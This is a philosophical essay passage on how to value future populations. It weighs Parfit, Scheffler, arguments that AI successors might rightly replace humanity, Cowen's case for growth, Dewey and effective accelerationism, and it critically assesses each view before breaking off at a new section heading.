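Suppose we can have either a million people with a wellbeing of 1,000 each, or a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, which makes their lives barely worth living. The larger population has a hundred times the total wellbeing, but each person in the smaller one is a thousand times better off. Parfit thinks the benefit to each person matters more here, so he prefers the smaller population. If we counted only the total, we would have to accept what he calls the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that a large enough population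 with lives barely worth living is better than a population with excellent lives.

The principle doesn't settle every case. If *N* people could exist at level 100, or 2*N* other people at level 75, the larger population has 50% more total wellbeing, but each person has 25% less. Parfit finds this harder to decide, and he never says how much weight each half of the principle should have. He also sets inequality aside, and warns that other arguments might lead from his principle to the Repugnant Conclusion.

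For anyone worried about containers, the Wide Dual Principle has a further problem. It ranks futures by how many people there are and how much each of them benefits, regardless of who they are. If we replaced everyone in the Steady Future with other people whose lives were equally good, the ranking would stay the same. Parfit adds that the future is good because it is good for the people in it. This explanation is much like Chappell's point about the father, and it also leaves individuals replaceable in the ranking. Perhaps this is fine, since it is unclear what complaint is left when nobody yet exists to be replaced.

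### Successors as heirs

Samuel Scheffler thinks that this whole way of approaching the future starts in the wrong place. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that we have good reasons to care about our successors whether or not philosophers ever agree on how to rank populations, and he asks why anyone's motives should depend on such a ranking. He describes four kinds of reason, apart from any general duty to do good:

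- *Love*. Many people love humanity, and would be horrified if it came to an end.
- *Interest*. Much of what we do would seem pointless to us if nobody were going to live after us.
- *Value*. To value music or science is partly to want people to go on making music and doing science.
- *Reciprocity*. Future people depend on us for their existence and the state of the world they are born into, while we depend on them for the confidence that our own activities are worthwhile.

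The claim about interest is easiest to see in a thought experiment from his earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), in which everyone on Earth becomes infertile but lives out a normal lifespan. Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that was fifty years away would have little reason to continue, and even activities without distant goals might come to seem empty. If he is right, we depend on people who don't exist yet far more than we usually notice. But this is a guess about how people would react, and some might carry on enjoying food and music much as before.

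All four reasons rest on what Scheffler calls a conservative disposition, though not in the party-political sense. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that we should regret losing a valuable thing even if something more valuable replaces it. Suppose we could either add something worth 5 units of value without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. The net gain is the same, so someone who only wants to maximise value wouldn't mind which we did. Cohen would keep what we already have. Scheffler emphasises that *valuing* a thing involves being attached to it as well as thinking it valuable, and he thinks we can't be attached in this way to things that don't exist yet. His concern for the future therefore comes from attachments to humanity and to things that exist now or existed in the past, and it includes successors as the people who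 will continue them.

Scheffler's view fits the Steady Future well, because its people still have meals with friends, make music and bring up children. The successors in the Growing Future may have dropped all of this, which invites the objection that Scheffler's view favours whoever resembles us. Most of his reasons would give us no cause to be pleased for successors who had wonderful lives but no interest in anything humans have ever cared about. Yet if those successors were in agony, their agony would surely matter as much as ours.

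Scheffler has a partial answer, since he never claims that his reasons are the only ones. We can have a general duty not to let strange beings suffer and still hope that there will be somebody to play string quartets. His view also allows for change. A tradition can change a great deal and still continue, and successors without human bodies could be heirs to our science. But the answer is weaker when our attachments are bad, and many people have been devoted to traditions that included slavery. We could say that an attachment gives us reasons only if its object is valuable, but then we need some way other than our attachment to tell what is valuable.

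In a critical review of the book, Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler describes what we do care about, whereas the usual question is what we should care about. She also thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to our own interest when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. On this reading, a large part of the reason to protect their happiness is that we feel better about our own lives as we cycle to work. I think this is a fair criticism of self-interest as a *main* reason. It has less force against love as a reason, because someone who loves humanity isn't thinking about how she feels about her own life.

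Parfit distinguishes which outcome is better from what we ought to do, and that distinction may help here. A mother may be right to save her own child rather than two strangers' children, but that doesn't make two deaths a better outcome than one. In the same way, we may be right to give special weight to heirs of our own traditions even if a future without them would be just as good. If we read Scheffler this way, he and Parfit disagree less than it first appears. But Parfit also warns that if every generation favours people who already exist over those who come later, each step may look reasonable while the steps together wreck the Earth.

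We can also make the mistake of valuing our heirs only for what they preserve. If all we want from a great-granddaughter is that she keeps the string quartets going, we don't value her for her own sake. Scheffler avoids this by hoping that our successors will flourish as well as continue the chain of generations. Others are less careful. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes a researcher at a major AI company who said it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. But a system could learn from every love letter ever written without loving anyone. Whether it would be our heir in any sense that Scheffler cares about depends on whether it values anything, and learning from human text doesn't show that it does.

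### The worthy successor

The researcher was attending a symposium in New York in September 2025, organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who interviews people about what should come after humanity. Faggella thinks the moral aim of building advanced AI should be a *worthy successor*. He defines this as an intelligence, whether or not it resembles us, so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it determine the future path of life instead of humanity.

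In his essays, Faggella gives a worthy successor two main traits. One is *consciousness*, meaning that there is something it is like to be the successor. The other is *autopoiesis*, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced as a term for the way a living cell continually produces and maintains itself. Faggella uses it more broadly to describe a being that keeps developing new powers and discovering new kinds of experience and value. Robert Wright (2026) discussed both traits with Faggella in *AI After Us*, along with whether it matters if an AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid.

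Consciousness matters because without it a future couldn't be good for the successors, however clever they were. But a conscious successor could be miserable, and we don't usually think one person should step aside for another merely because the other is conscious too. Some people nevertheless treat consciousness as the decisive trait, and the title Faggella gave his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes it sound sufficient by itself.

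Why autopoiesis should make a successor worthy is harder to explain. A conscious tyrant who kept inventing new forms of torture would be developing new powers and discovering new kinds of experience. Consciousness and autopoiesis therefore can't be enough, and the definition has to exclude the tyrant some other way, presumably because nobody would gladly hand it the future. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a different requirement, that a successor be able to adapt. This is reasonable to want, since a successor that can't adapt may not last, but it isn't enough to make a successor worthy, because bindweed also adapts very well.

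The definition also depends on who "you" are. According to Vox, the symposium audience applauded loudly when Faggella suggested that AI might spread consciousness much further than humans can, but Samuel expects that most people would find the group's views repugnant. If the test is what people would gladly prefer, whether an AI is a worthy successor depends on whether we ask that audience or the general public. If the test is what people would prefer after learning the facts and thinking clearly, we need to know what they would look for in a successor.

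In his favourite image, Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it, and he asks whether we should let a better torch take over. This is very close to Regan's cup, because the torch matters on account of the flame and we can light another torch when it burns out. Although Faggella talks about the worth of the successor, the image suggests that he really values the experiences the successor would have.

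### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller gives a more explicit argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly like this:

1. If we can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. Before very long, we will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
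3. We could therefore create creatures whose lives would be much better than human lives.
4. Humans use resources that could support these creatures instead.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a fairly small cost to the people now alive, for example if everyone stopped having children.
6. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to the artificial creatures.

The creatures matter here as beneficiaries, whether or not they are admirable or our heirs. The first premise needs something like Parfit's Wide Principle, because the creatures would be different individuals from the humans who would otherwise have lived, so no particular member of a future generation would be better off. Suppose the choice is between ten billion humans at level 100 and twenty billion artificial creatures at level 200. The creatures' total would be four trillion, compared with one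 trillion for the humans, and each creature would have twice as much as each human. Both halves of the Wide Dual Principle favour the artificial creatures, at least if they count as people. Anyone who uses the principle to explain why Clare should wait has to take this result seriously.

The comparison changes if we aren't sure the creatures would be conscious. Suppose they are conscious with probability *p*, and their existence has no value otherwise. Their expected total is then 4*p* trillion, which exceeds the humans' one trillion only if *p* is above a quarter. The third premise also depends on our knowing which lives are best, and a hedonist might build nothing but happiness machines.

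Scheffler's infertility scenario counts against the fifth premise. If much of what people do would feel pointless without successors, a childless last generation would lose a great deal. A defender of Shiller could reply that those people would have artificial successors, whom they could teach science and music. This might comfort some people, but it makes the size of that loss depend on whether the new creatures would be heirs, which Shiller's argument otherwise leaves out.

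I think the weakest step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. If the only resources were those of one crowded planet, every human might take up room that a happier creature could have used. But if the artificial creatures had every galaxy within reach except the Milky Way, they would lose only one part in 20 billion of what they could otherwise have used. Someone who cares only about the total would still count this as a loss, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty about whether the creatures would be conscious at all. So the argument at most supports creating such creatures. It gives very little support to human extinction, unless sharing the Universe with us would endanger them. Replacement is also not our only option with advanced AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York symposium that AI could simply remain a tool.

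### Objections to replacing humanity

Samuel's main objection in Vox is that value is always value *to* someone. When people say a more valuable species should replace us, she asks to whom it would be more valuable, and answers that "we're valuable to us".

She could mean that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody. Parfit's Wide Principle gives a similar role to what is good for people, but it doesn't help her, because artificial creatures with good lives would be somebody too. Or she could mean that we are entitled to judge the future by what matters to us. This gives humans a reason to resist replacement, much as a family may refuse to give up its house to a happier family. But it doesn't show that the future would be worse if humans were replaced, and the artificial creatures could say just as truly that they are valuable to themselves. So the objection is better understood as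 a claim about what we may refuse to do than about which future is best.

Samuel also rejects the common reply that technology should only cure diseases and otherwise leave humans as they are. She points out that *Homo sapiens* has always been changing, and that farming even changed the shape of our jaws. I think she is right that we can't base the case against replacement on a fixed human nature. Our descendants in a million years will probably be strange to us whatever we do, and someone who accepts them because they are descended from us has to explain why descent should matter so much.

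In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks instead why such views spread. People who work on advanced AI may believe both that they are good people and that their work could end in disaster. Kulveit thinks this tension grows as the technology gets closer, and that it is strongest among people socially close to those who build it. Ideas that relieve the tension therefore spread more easily, and the most attractive ones make the builder a hero, put him on the right side of history, and promise a good future. The idea that AI is our rightful heir does all three. Kulveit adds that this is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. Other people tell themselves that it is better if the good guys build the technology, or that the risk isn't very high.

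Kulveit's account may well be true, but it doesn't refute Shiller. People can believe something for comforting reasons and still be right, and none of Shiller's premises is about how AI researchers feel. The account can, however, weaken the evidence from researchers' agreement. If a view would spread among AI researchers whether or not it was true, the fact that many clever researchers hold it is weak evidence for it. Likewise, humans would probably think that humans should survive even if there were no good reason for it, so the popularity of that belief isn't much evidence either.

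### Which comes first?

Suppose someone says that the Growing Future is good because its successors are worthy. She might call them worthy because they will achieve great goods, such as new kinds of knowledge and joy. Then she is judging the future by its goods, and "worthy" only means likely to achieve them. Or she might say that whatever worthy successors choose is good *because* they choose it. Then she needs another standard for worthiness, since it would be circular to call them worthy because they choose good things. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. She may think instead that the successors would only be better *judges* of what is good, but this assumes that some things are good independently of their judgment.

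One way out of the dilemma is to deny that either the goods or the successors come first. Happiness can't exist without someone to feel it, nor friendship without friends. When the father wants his daughter to be happy, his concern for her happiness is part of his concern for her. So perhaps we can't value a good life and the one who lives it separately, and the dilemma wrongly requires us to.

We can consider who lives in a future separately from how their lives go, even though neither can exist without the other. Every rectangle has both a length and a width, but we can still ask what happens to its area if we change only the length. Similarly, we can imagine the same people in the Steady Future living long, friendly lives or lives full of torture. The first future is obviously better, and the people are the same in both, so how their lives go must matter to the ranking.

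If the reply were right about futures, we would also expect it to matter who lives in them, even when the lives are equally good. It plainly matters with an existing daughter, whose father wouldn't accept a different, equally happy girl in exchange. But Velleman gives a good reason why this doesn't carry over to people who don't exist yet. He imagines a fourteen-year-old who decides to have a baby. Her family thinks beforehand that she shouldn't, but once the child is born they love him and are glad of him, without giving up their earlier judgement. Velleman thinks this is because they could think only about *a child born to a fourteen-year-old* before the birth, and now they can think about *him*. We can love only someone we are acquainted with. When we choose between distant futures, we know the successors only by description, so there is nobody yet whom we could refuse to exchange.

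The reply is stronger when the successors are a different kind of being. What is good for someone depends on what she is like, and a creature that never felt lonely might not need friends. So we can't judge how well unknown successors would live by counting how many human goods they have. We would have to know a fair amount about them to know what a good life for them would be. This is a real objection to ranking futures by a fixed list of goods.

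Judging a future by who lives in it still doesn't tell us whether a future of happy otters would be better or worse than one of happy humans. We might prefer the humans because their lives contain more kinds of good, but then we are judging the future by its goods again. Or we might appeal to qualities we admire for their own sake, perhaps kindness. Many people would think better of a future in which the successors were kind to one another, even if kindness made nobody any happier. This standard of worthiness wouldn't depend on what the successors achieve or choose. But if their kindness makes the future better in itself, then kindness is one of the goods. The disagreement is then about how much weight to give such qualities compared with happiness or knowledge.

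The claim about heirs is harder to add to the list of goods. Scheffler's point is that *we* have reasons to want our traditions to continue because they are ours, and simply counting their continuation as a good would leave that out. A stranger from another galaxy, comparing the same futures, might have no such reasons and be making no mistake. So two people can agree about how good each future would be even if one of them has more reason to hope for a particular one.

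## Whether more capability is good whatever it is used for

The successors in the Growing Future become more powerful every century. Many people would count this in that future's favour, even though nobody can say what the successors will do with their powers. A society that can cure diseases and divert asteroids seems better placed than one that can't, whatever else it wants. Some people argue that capability is a means to almost anything, and others that its growth is worthwhile in itself. Both groups have to answer an argument more than two thousand years old.

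### Aristotle's regress

Aristotle notes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we do many things for the sake of something else. People make bridles so that others can ride, soldiers ride to carry out the general's strategy, and the general wants victory. He argues that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would go on forever and our desire would be "empty and vain".

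Suppose a train ticket could only be exchanged for another ticket, that one for a third, and so on, and no ticket ever let anyone board a train. However many tickets someone collected, she would have nothing worth having. Goals that serve only each other have the same problem. If a man works only to pay for his car and drives only to get to work, each activity gives him a reason for the other, but nothing gives him a reason to do both.

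So we must want at least one thing for its own sake if wanting anything is to have a point. It doesn't follow that there is only one such thing, just as every road can lead somewhere without all roads leading to the same place. Aristotle allows for this, though critics often accuse him of overlooking it because he moves so quickly to "the chief good". His sentence about the chief good begins with "if", and a few chapters later he allows that there may be several final ends. He says we would choose honour, pleasure and reason even if nothing came of them.

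The argument also doesn't show that what we want for its own sake is any good. A miser who loves money for itself avoids the regress, because he doesn't want the money for the sake of anything else. To rule him out, Aristotle has to add that wealth is "merely useful and for the sake of something else". This seems true, but the regress argument doesn't establish it.

We also don't have to know the final end in advance. A mother who teaches her daughter to read doesn't know which books the girl will love, but reading is worth teaching because some of the books will be worth reading. Growing powers could also be worth having because they will serve something good that we can't yet describe. But if each new power is good only because it leads to more power, there is nothing to make any of them good.

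Aristotle's point about wealth applies only partly to capability, because capability also includes knowledge. He lists sight and intelligence among the things people pursue even when nothing else comes with them, and an astronomer who learns how stars form may gain something of final value even if no one ever uses it. A society that becomes more capable will therefore usually gain some final value. But the astronomer's discovery would be just as valuable if it made nobody more powerful, so it gives us no reason to want power for its own sake.

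### The use of use

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition*, finds the same regress in the way a whole society thinks. A carpenter fells a tree for its wood and cuts up the wood for a chair. While he works, he chooses his tools and the number of helpers to suit the chair. Once he has finished it, the chair becomes a means too, either to somebody's comfort or to whatever he can get in exchange. A society that judges everything as the carpenter judges his tools will immediately turn every end it reaches into a means.

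Arendt explains the problem by distinguishing "in order to" from "for the sake of". A carpenter planes wood *in order to* make a chair. But a society that prizes usefulness itself does everything *for the sake of* usefulness, and then nobody can say what usefulness is useful for. She quotes the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, who asked the utilitarians of his day, "And what is the use of use?" In *Between past and future*, she connects this problem with a belief in endless progress, in which "the aim of today becomes the means of a better tomorrow".

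Utilitarians who care about happiness can easily answer Lessing's question by saying that usefulness is good because it leads to happiness. The question is hard only for people who value usefulness with no further purpose in mind, including anyone who praises the Growing Future just because its inhabitants can do more each century.

Arendt doubts that it helps to call something an "end in itself". Every end is an end while we pursue it, so the phrase may add nothing, and an end we have reached no longer guides what we do. She is right about chairs, since a chair no longer guides the carpenter's work once it is finished. But things with final value needn't be targets. For example, an afternoon with a friend is still valuable after the friend arrives.

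She also fears that if people make themselves the only end, they will treat the rest of the world as material, seeing every tree as potential wood and the wind only as something that cools or warms them. This isn't inevitable, because someone can value both people and forests for their own sake. But as a society that thinks like the carpenter becomes more capable, it can treat more of the world as material, such as rivers it previously couldn't dam.

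### All-purpose means

The simplest reply to Lessing is that capability is for whatever people turn out to want. John Rawls gave this idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, their talents, or what they thought made life worth living. They could ask for *primary goods*, which are useful for almost any plan of life, but not for a cathedral or an opera house, since they might turn out to be neither religious nor musical. Rawls's list of these goods includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

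Rawls can accept Aristotle's argument. Primary goods such as income are mainly means, and each person has ends that these goods can serve, although the people choosing don't know what those ends are. We know even less about the ends of successors a million years from now, so one could argue that they too would be better off with more all-purpose means.

The comparison fails because Rawls's people choose their shares under institutions that protect everyone's basic rights. He adds that nobody has to accept a larger share of wealth than they want, so a monk can give his money away. But the monk would still be endangered by other people's power if, for example, the country next door built a laboratory that could make new plagues. Something that is useful to each person who has it may therefore be bad for everyone if many people have it. Rawls never concluded that a society should keep getting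 richer forever, and under his account of just savings, it may stop.

Sagan's point about knowledge also holds for any all-purpose means. A burglar can use a crowbar as well as a fireman can.

### Cowen's case for growth

The American economist Tyler Cowen makes a more ambitious case in *Stubborn Attachments*. He doesn't think that growth is good whatever comes of it. If the world were going to end tomorrow, he says, there would be little point in raising the growth rate, and after feeding the hungry we might as well hold a party. He thinks growth matters because of what it brings over a very long time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

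1. Many different things matter, including wellbeing, justice and beauty, and none of them always outweighs the rest.
2. People in the future matter as much as people now.
3. Over long periods, a society that grows faster ends up with more wellbeing and more of the other things that matter.
4. The benefits of growth compound, so they eventually outweigh almost any benefit that comes only once.
5. So, within certain limits, we should do whatever most increases the rate of growth that we can sustain.

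He illustrates the fourth step with the economist Frank Knight's *Crusonia plant*, an imaginary crop that grows without tending, perhaps by five per cent a year. A flower that dies after a month may be lovelier, but the plant will eventually have yielded so much that the flower's advantages hardly count. Real growth rates matter in the same way. By Cowen's figures, a country with an average income of $500 takes just over eighty years to reach $25,000 if it grows at five per cent a year, and 393 years at one per cent.

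Cowen hopes this will also help people who disagree about values. Suppose one society offers 10 units of beauty and 5 of justice every year for ever. Another starts with 2 of each, but its beauty and justice grow by two per cent a year. After about 82 years, the growing society is ahead on both, so people no longer have to agree on how much justice a unit of beauty is worth. This works only if growth increases everything that matters. If growth replaces wilderness with suburbs, people who care about wilderness will still disagree with people who don't.

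Cowen wants to maximise growth in *Wealth Plus*, which includes what gross domestic product (GDP) measures but also counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the natural environment, among other things. Fourteen-hour working days might raise this year's GDP, but they would take away people's leisure and eventually wear them out. He also believes that nearly absolute human rights limit what may be done for growth, so nobody may take a kidney by force even if someone else needs it more. And he wants growth to last, which means looking after the environment and keeping society stable. The Shah of Iran modernised his country very quickly, but a revolution followed and the economy shrank.

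The historical part of the case is strong. Cowen estimates that the American standard of living has risen at least five- to sevenfold since 1900, when fewer than a quarter of households had running water. Life expectancy in Western Europe was still about forty at the end of the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone would choose to return to those conditions, though the benefits were sometimes slow to arrive. Many British workers saw no large rise in wages until the 1840s, decades into the industrial revolution.

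It is less clear how much further growth adds. Cowen cites research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers suggesting that each doubling of income raises reported wellbeing by about the same amount. If so, going from $500 to $25,000 brings the same gain as going from $25,000 to $1.25 million. Steady growth would still overtake any fixed advantage in the end, but wellbeing would rise in a straight line while income rose exponentially. (A society that always had a reason to save for a richer tomorrow might also never spend anything, which is a separate problem.)

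The bigger difficulty is what to include in Wealth Plus. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks we should look at what people can do and be, and points out that people in the Indian state of Kerala have relatively good health and education despite low incomes. Cowen replies that health counts in Wealth Plus too, so Kerala is richer than it appears in the usual statistics. That is fair, but if we put everything good into Wealth Plus, it becomes true by definition that more of it is better, and we need to know what is good before we can measure Wealth Plus. If we leave some goods out, we need a reason to think people will use their wealth to get them.

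### A model of power and use

Suppose that a capability of size *K* lets a society bring about anything from an outcome worth −*K* to one worth +*K*. The society uses it fully well with probability *p*, and fully badly otherwise. The expected value of having it is then

*pK* − (1 − *p*)*K* = *K*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 0.6, a capability of 100 is worth 20, and doubling the capability doubles its value to 40. If *p* is 0.4, the same capability is worth −20, and doubling it lowers its value to −40. If *p* is one half, the capability is worth nothing, however large it is. So more capability helps only if *p* is more than one half, and to judge whether it is, we need some view about how the society will use its powers.

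Real societies use some of their powers well and others badly, and leave some idle. We can allow for this by replacing 2*p* − 1 with the average quality of use, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the result is the same. The threshold for *p* rises if we give bads more weight than goods. MacAskill estimates that bads deserve 4 to 10 times the weight, so *p* would have to exceed 0.8 at the low end of his range and about 0.91 at the high end.

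It also matters whether *p* stays the same as capability grows. Suppose a society doubles its capability from 100 to 200, but new powers arrive faster than people learn to handle them, and *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The expected value drops from 60 to 40, although *p* is still above one half. The historical record is limited evidence that *p* will hold steady. It suggests that people have used their growing powers fairly well for the last two centuries, at least as far as humans are concerned. But no society before the twentieth century had weapons that could destroy civilisation, and handling lesser powers well doesn't show that people can handle greater ones.

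More options can't hurt a person who always recognises the bad ones and refuses them. If the society refuses half of what would otherwise be bad uses, *p* only has to exceed one third. If it refuses all of them, capability is worth having whenever *p* is above zero. Keeping options open seems obviously sensible when we assume that somebody will be able to tell the good uses from the bad ones and have the authority to stop the bad ones. Proposals for a *long reflection*, a period of careful thought before humanity does anything irreversible, are attempts to make that assumption true.

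Cowen also argues that a richer tyrant would conquer a small, quiet society like that of Tolkien's hobbits. Someone will have tanks and nuclear weapons whether we like it or not, he says, so the more benevolent societies had better be richer and more technologically advanced.

This is a good reason for benevolent societies not to fall behind, but it doesn't support more capability for everyone. Suppose a benevolent society has 60 units of capability and a tyranny has 40, and the chance that all the capability goes to good use equals the benevolent society's share of it. Then *p* is 0.6 and the expected value is 20. If the benevolent society invents something that adds 50 units and the tyranny copies it, they have 110 and 90 units, and *p* falls to 0.55. The total has doubled to 200, but the expected value is still 20.

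Cowen also says that pessimists should accept his conclusion, because growth only needs to be *possible*. If there is some chance of a Crusonia plant, even a small one, the vast benefits will dominate the calculation. But growing powers might also lead to evils that sustain themselves and grow just as steadily. The outcome would then depend on which chance is larger, as it did with unknown goods and evils, and *p* was supposed to settle that.

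Someone who defends capability as a means therefore needs a view about how it will be used. It may be enough to have good reason to think that the successors will avoid cruelty and correct their mistakes, without knowing what art or science they will pursue. The description of the Growing Future gives no such reason.

### Developing powers as an end

Other people think developing our powers is worthwhile in itself. If they are right, they have an answer to Lessing, and part of the value of developing our powers doesn't depend on what those powers lead to.

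Karl Marx wrote in the third volume of *Capital* (1894) that people will always have to work to meet their needs, but that true freedom begins beyond this work, with the development of human powers as an end in itself. He thought a shorter working day was the basic condition for this freedom. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, he describes real wealth as the full development of people's creative abilities, not measured by any standard set in advance. Of the writers discussed here, he sounds the most like someone describing the Growing Future while living in it.

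But the powers Marx has in mind belong to individuals. A society's capability can grow while its members' powers wither, as when a country has enormous productive power but most of its people spend twelve hours a day minding one machine. Marx thought that capitalism often had this effect. It is also hard to do without a yardstick. Nobody can develop every power, since someone who spends years becoming a concert pianist can't spend those same years training as a surgeon. And lying and tormenting are human powers too. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels look forward to a society in which each person's free development is the condition for everyone else's. That condition would rule out tormenting others, but only by introducing a standard for which powers people should develop and how they may use them.

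Sen's view is easy to confuse with praise of power because he calls the things he values *capabilities*. He means a person's real options, not what a society can bring about. Robeyns explains in *Freedom and Responsibility* that a real opportunity to live in a decent house is a capability, while living in one is a *functioning*. Rawls's primary goods are only means to such options, and some people need more of them than others. A wheelchair user may need a much larger income than her neighbour to get around equally well.

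In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argues that these real options are both the main end of development and the main means to it. A girl who can go to school has something worth having in itself, and she will probably also earn more and have healthier children. Sen illustrates the value of having an option by comparing a rich man who fasts with a destitute man who starves. Both may eat equally little, but the rich man could choose to eat, and most of us think this makes him better off.

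This shows that an option can matter even if nobody takes it up, but not that every option matters. A fortieth brand of washing powder gives shoppers an extra choice but hardly improves their lives. Sen cares about options to do and be what people, on reflection, have reason to value, so his view already includes a judgement about use. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach with him, argued in 2003 that he should say more about which options count, since some freedoms are trivial and others are bad. A good society would not include the freedom to beat one's wife, for example.

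People's real options can also expand without much growth in wealth or technology. Robeyns emphasises time with friends, taking part in a neighbourhood and enjoying nature, none of which needs many resources. Some people's material options also reduce those of others. She cites an estimate by Lucas Chancel and Thomas Piketty that each person could emit about 1.2 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year until 2100 if warming is to stay within two degrees, while the average North American emits 20 tonnes. Sen's view may therefore favour the Steady Future, whose people can already do most of what they have reason to value.

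### Dewey and the burglar

The American philosopher John Dewey came closest to making growth the whole aim, though he was writing about education. In *Education as Growth*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he says that the educational process "has no end beyond itself; it is its own end". By growth he means a cumulative process in which what we do now shapes what we can do later. A child who learns to talk can then learn by asking questions, and what she learns helps her learn more.

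Critics objected that growth alone can't be the aim, because a burglar also grows when practice makes him faster at picking locks and better at planning his escapes. They argued that we also have to say in which direction people should grow. Dewey, in *Experience & Education* (1938), grants that a man may become more skilled as a burglar, but says the question is whether this kind of growth helps or hinders growth *in general*. Some experience makes a person better at one thing but leaves him with fewer chances to learn from new situations. Dewey counts growth as educational only if it leads to further growth.

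This reply is better than it may seem. A burglar has to hide what he does, distrust strangers and avoid most of the people he could learn from. Dewey had already made a similar point in *Democracy and Education* about criminal gangs, whose members share little except an interest in plunder and cut themselves off from everyone else. So he can criticise the burglar without a separate rule against theft.

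However, the reply depends on the facts about burglars. An unusually curious one might study metallurgy to understand safes, learn Italian to rob villas and take up painting to forge what he steals. He might keep growing in new directions all his life, and burglary would still be wrong. Dewey could add that the burglar's victims matter, and that losing their savings or living in fear holds back their growth. This seems right, but then he needs a principle about how people should treat one another, which the burglar's own development can't provide.

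The problem is worse for a whole civilisation. Neighbours, police and a conscience limit a burglar, and a life of crime takes away many of his options. A civilisation that conquered everyone else might keep gaining options, discovering new sciences and arts for a million years while its subjects lived in misery.

### Following the will of the universe

*Effective accelerationism*, often shortened to e/acc, is an online movement whose members want to speed up technological growth, including the development of AI. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who both write under pseudonyms, set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument starts from physics:

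1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more *free energy*, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. The universe favours futures in which matter has become better at this.
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are all results of this tendency. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation maintain itself and grow.
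3. Nobody understands so complex a system well enough to control it from above, and attempts to do so suppress the variety it needs in order to adapt.
4. So we should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe", towards larger and smarter civilisations that find and use ever more energy, whether or not their members are biological.

The physics is less certain than the first step suggests. The Crooks fluctuation theorem, on which the *Notes* rely, relates the probability of a process to that of the same process in reverse. The theorem doesn't imply that matter which captures more energy will become more common. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that some systems driven by an outside source of energy do adapt in this way, but that is a hypothesis about particular systems, not a law about the future of civilisation.

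Even if the tendency were real and universal, that wouldn't give us a reason to promote it. A reader of the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but that doesn't justify letting her die. John Stuart Mill made a more general objection in his essay *Nature* (1874). If following nature means obeying its laws, the advice is pointless because we can't do otherwise. If it means copying what happens when people don't interfere, we would have to stop building houses to keep out the rain.

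Defenders sometimes answer that it is useless to resist expansion, because civilisations that don't expand will lose to those that do. This is Cowen's worry about the hobbits again, and it may be true. But it is about what a good society might have to do to survive, not what makes a society good, just as bullies usually winning would be a reason to protect ourselves from them but not to admire bullying.

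Jezos and bayeslord also appeal to the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They conclude that we should encourage variety and competition. But fitness in this sense is only success at leaving descendants, which can increase without anything getting better. Competition may well be better than central planning at finding new uses for things, which is a reason to expect a larger *K* in the model. To show that *p* is also high, they would have to argue that the uses that win in competition are usually good.

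The *Notes* also change the aim. At the start, the universe favours turning free energy into *entropy*, which a forest fire does very quickly. By the end, civilisation is supposed to turn free energy into *utility*. But most of what Jezos and bayeslord say about utility concerns what helps a civilisation gather resources and grow. If that is all utility means, the aim is circular, because civilisation grows to find more utility, which it needs only in order to grow.

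The most famous later statement of similar ideas is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen, who names Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints. He also celebrates endless growth, but he insists that markets and machines work for *us*. So he treats growth as at least partly a means to human purposes, and people who use growth badly could defeat those purposes.

Jezos and bayeslord may not believe that expansion is the only end either. They answer the worry that a higher intelligence might be a "zombie", with no experiences, by saying that zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and a system that wins wars or markets might not need to feel anything. But if expansion were all that mattered, they would not need to answer the worry, because a galaxy of zombies would do just as well. Elsewhere they write of spreading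 "the light of consciousness" to the stars. Here they treat consciousness as a good, and someone who holds that view should prefer a small civilisation of conscious beings to a vast one in which nobody feels anything.

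## Leaving the purpose to better-informed successors

Someone who can't say what the Growing Future is for might reply that she doesn't have to. Our successors will have had much longer to think about it, so perhaps we can leave the question to them and concentrate on putting them in a position to answer it. This would also excuse Parfit for naming no goods.

The reply relies on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. For example, a farmer can buy one of two fields. One has water under it and is worth £100,000 to her, while the other is dry and worth nothing, and she can't tell which is which. Choosing today has an expected value of £50,000. If a survey next month will find the water, the chance to wait is worth up to another £50,000. But it is worth nothing if she won't read the survey, if she has run out of money by then, or if somebody else has already bought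 the field with the water.

### From a rocket to a waystation

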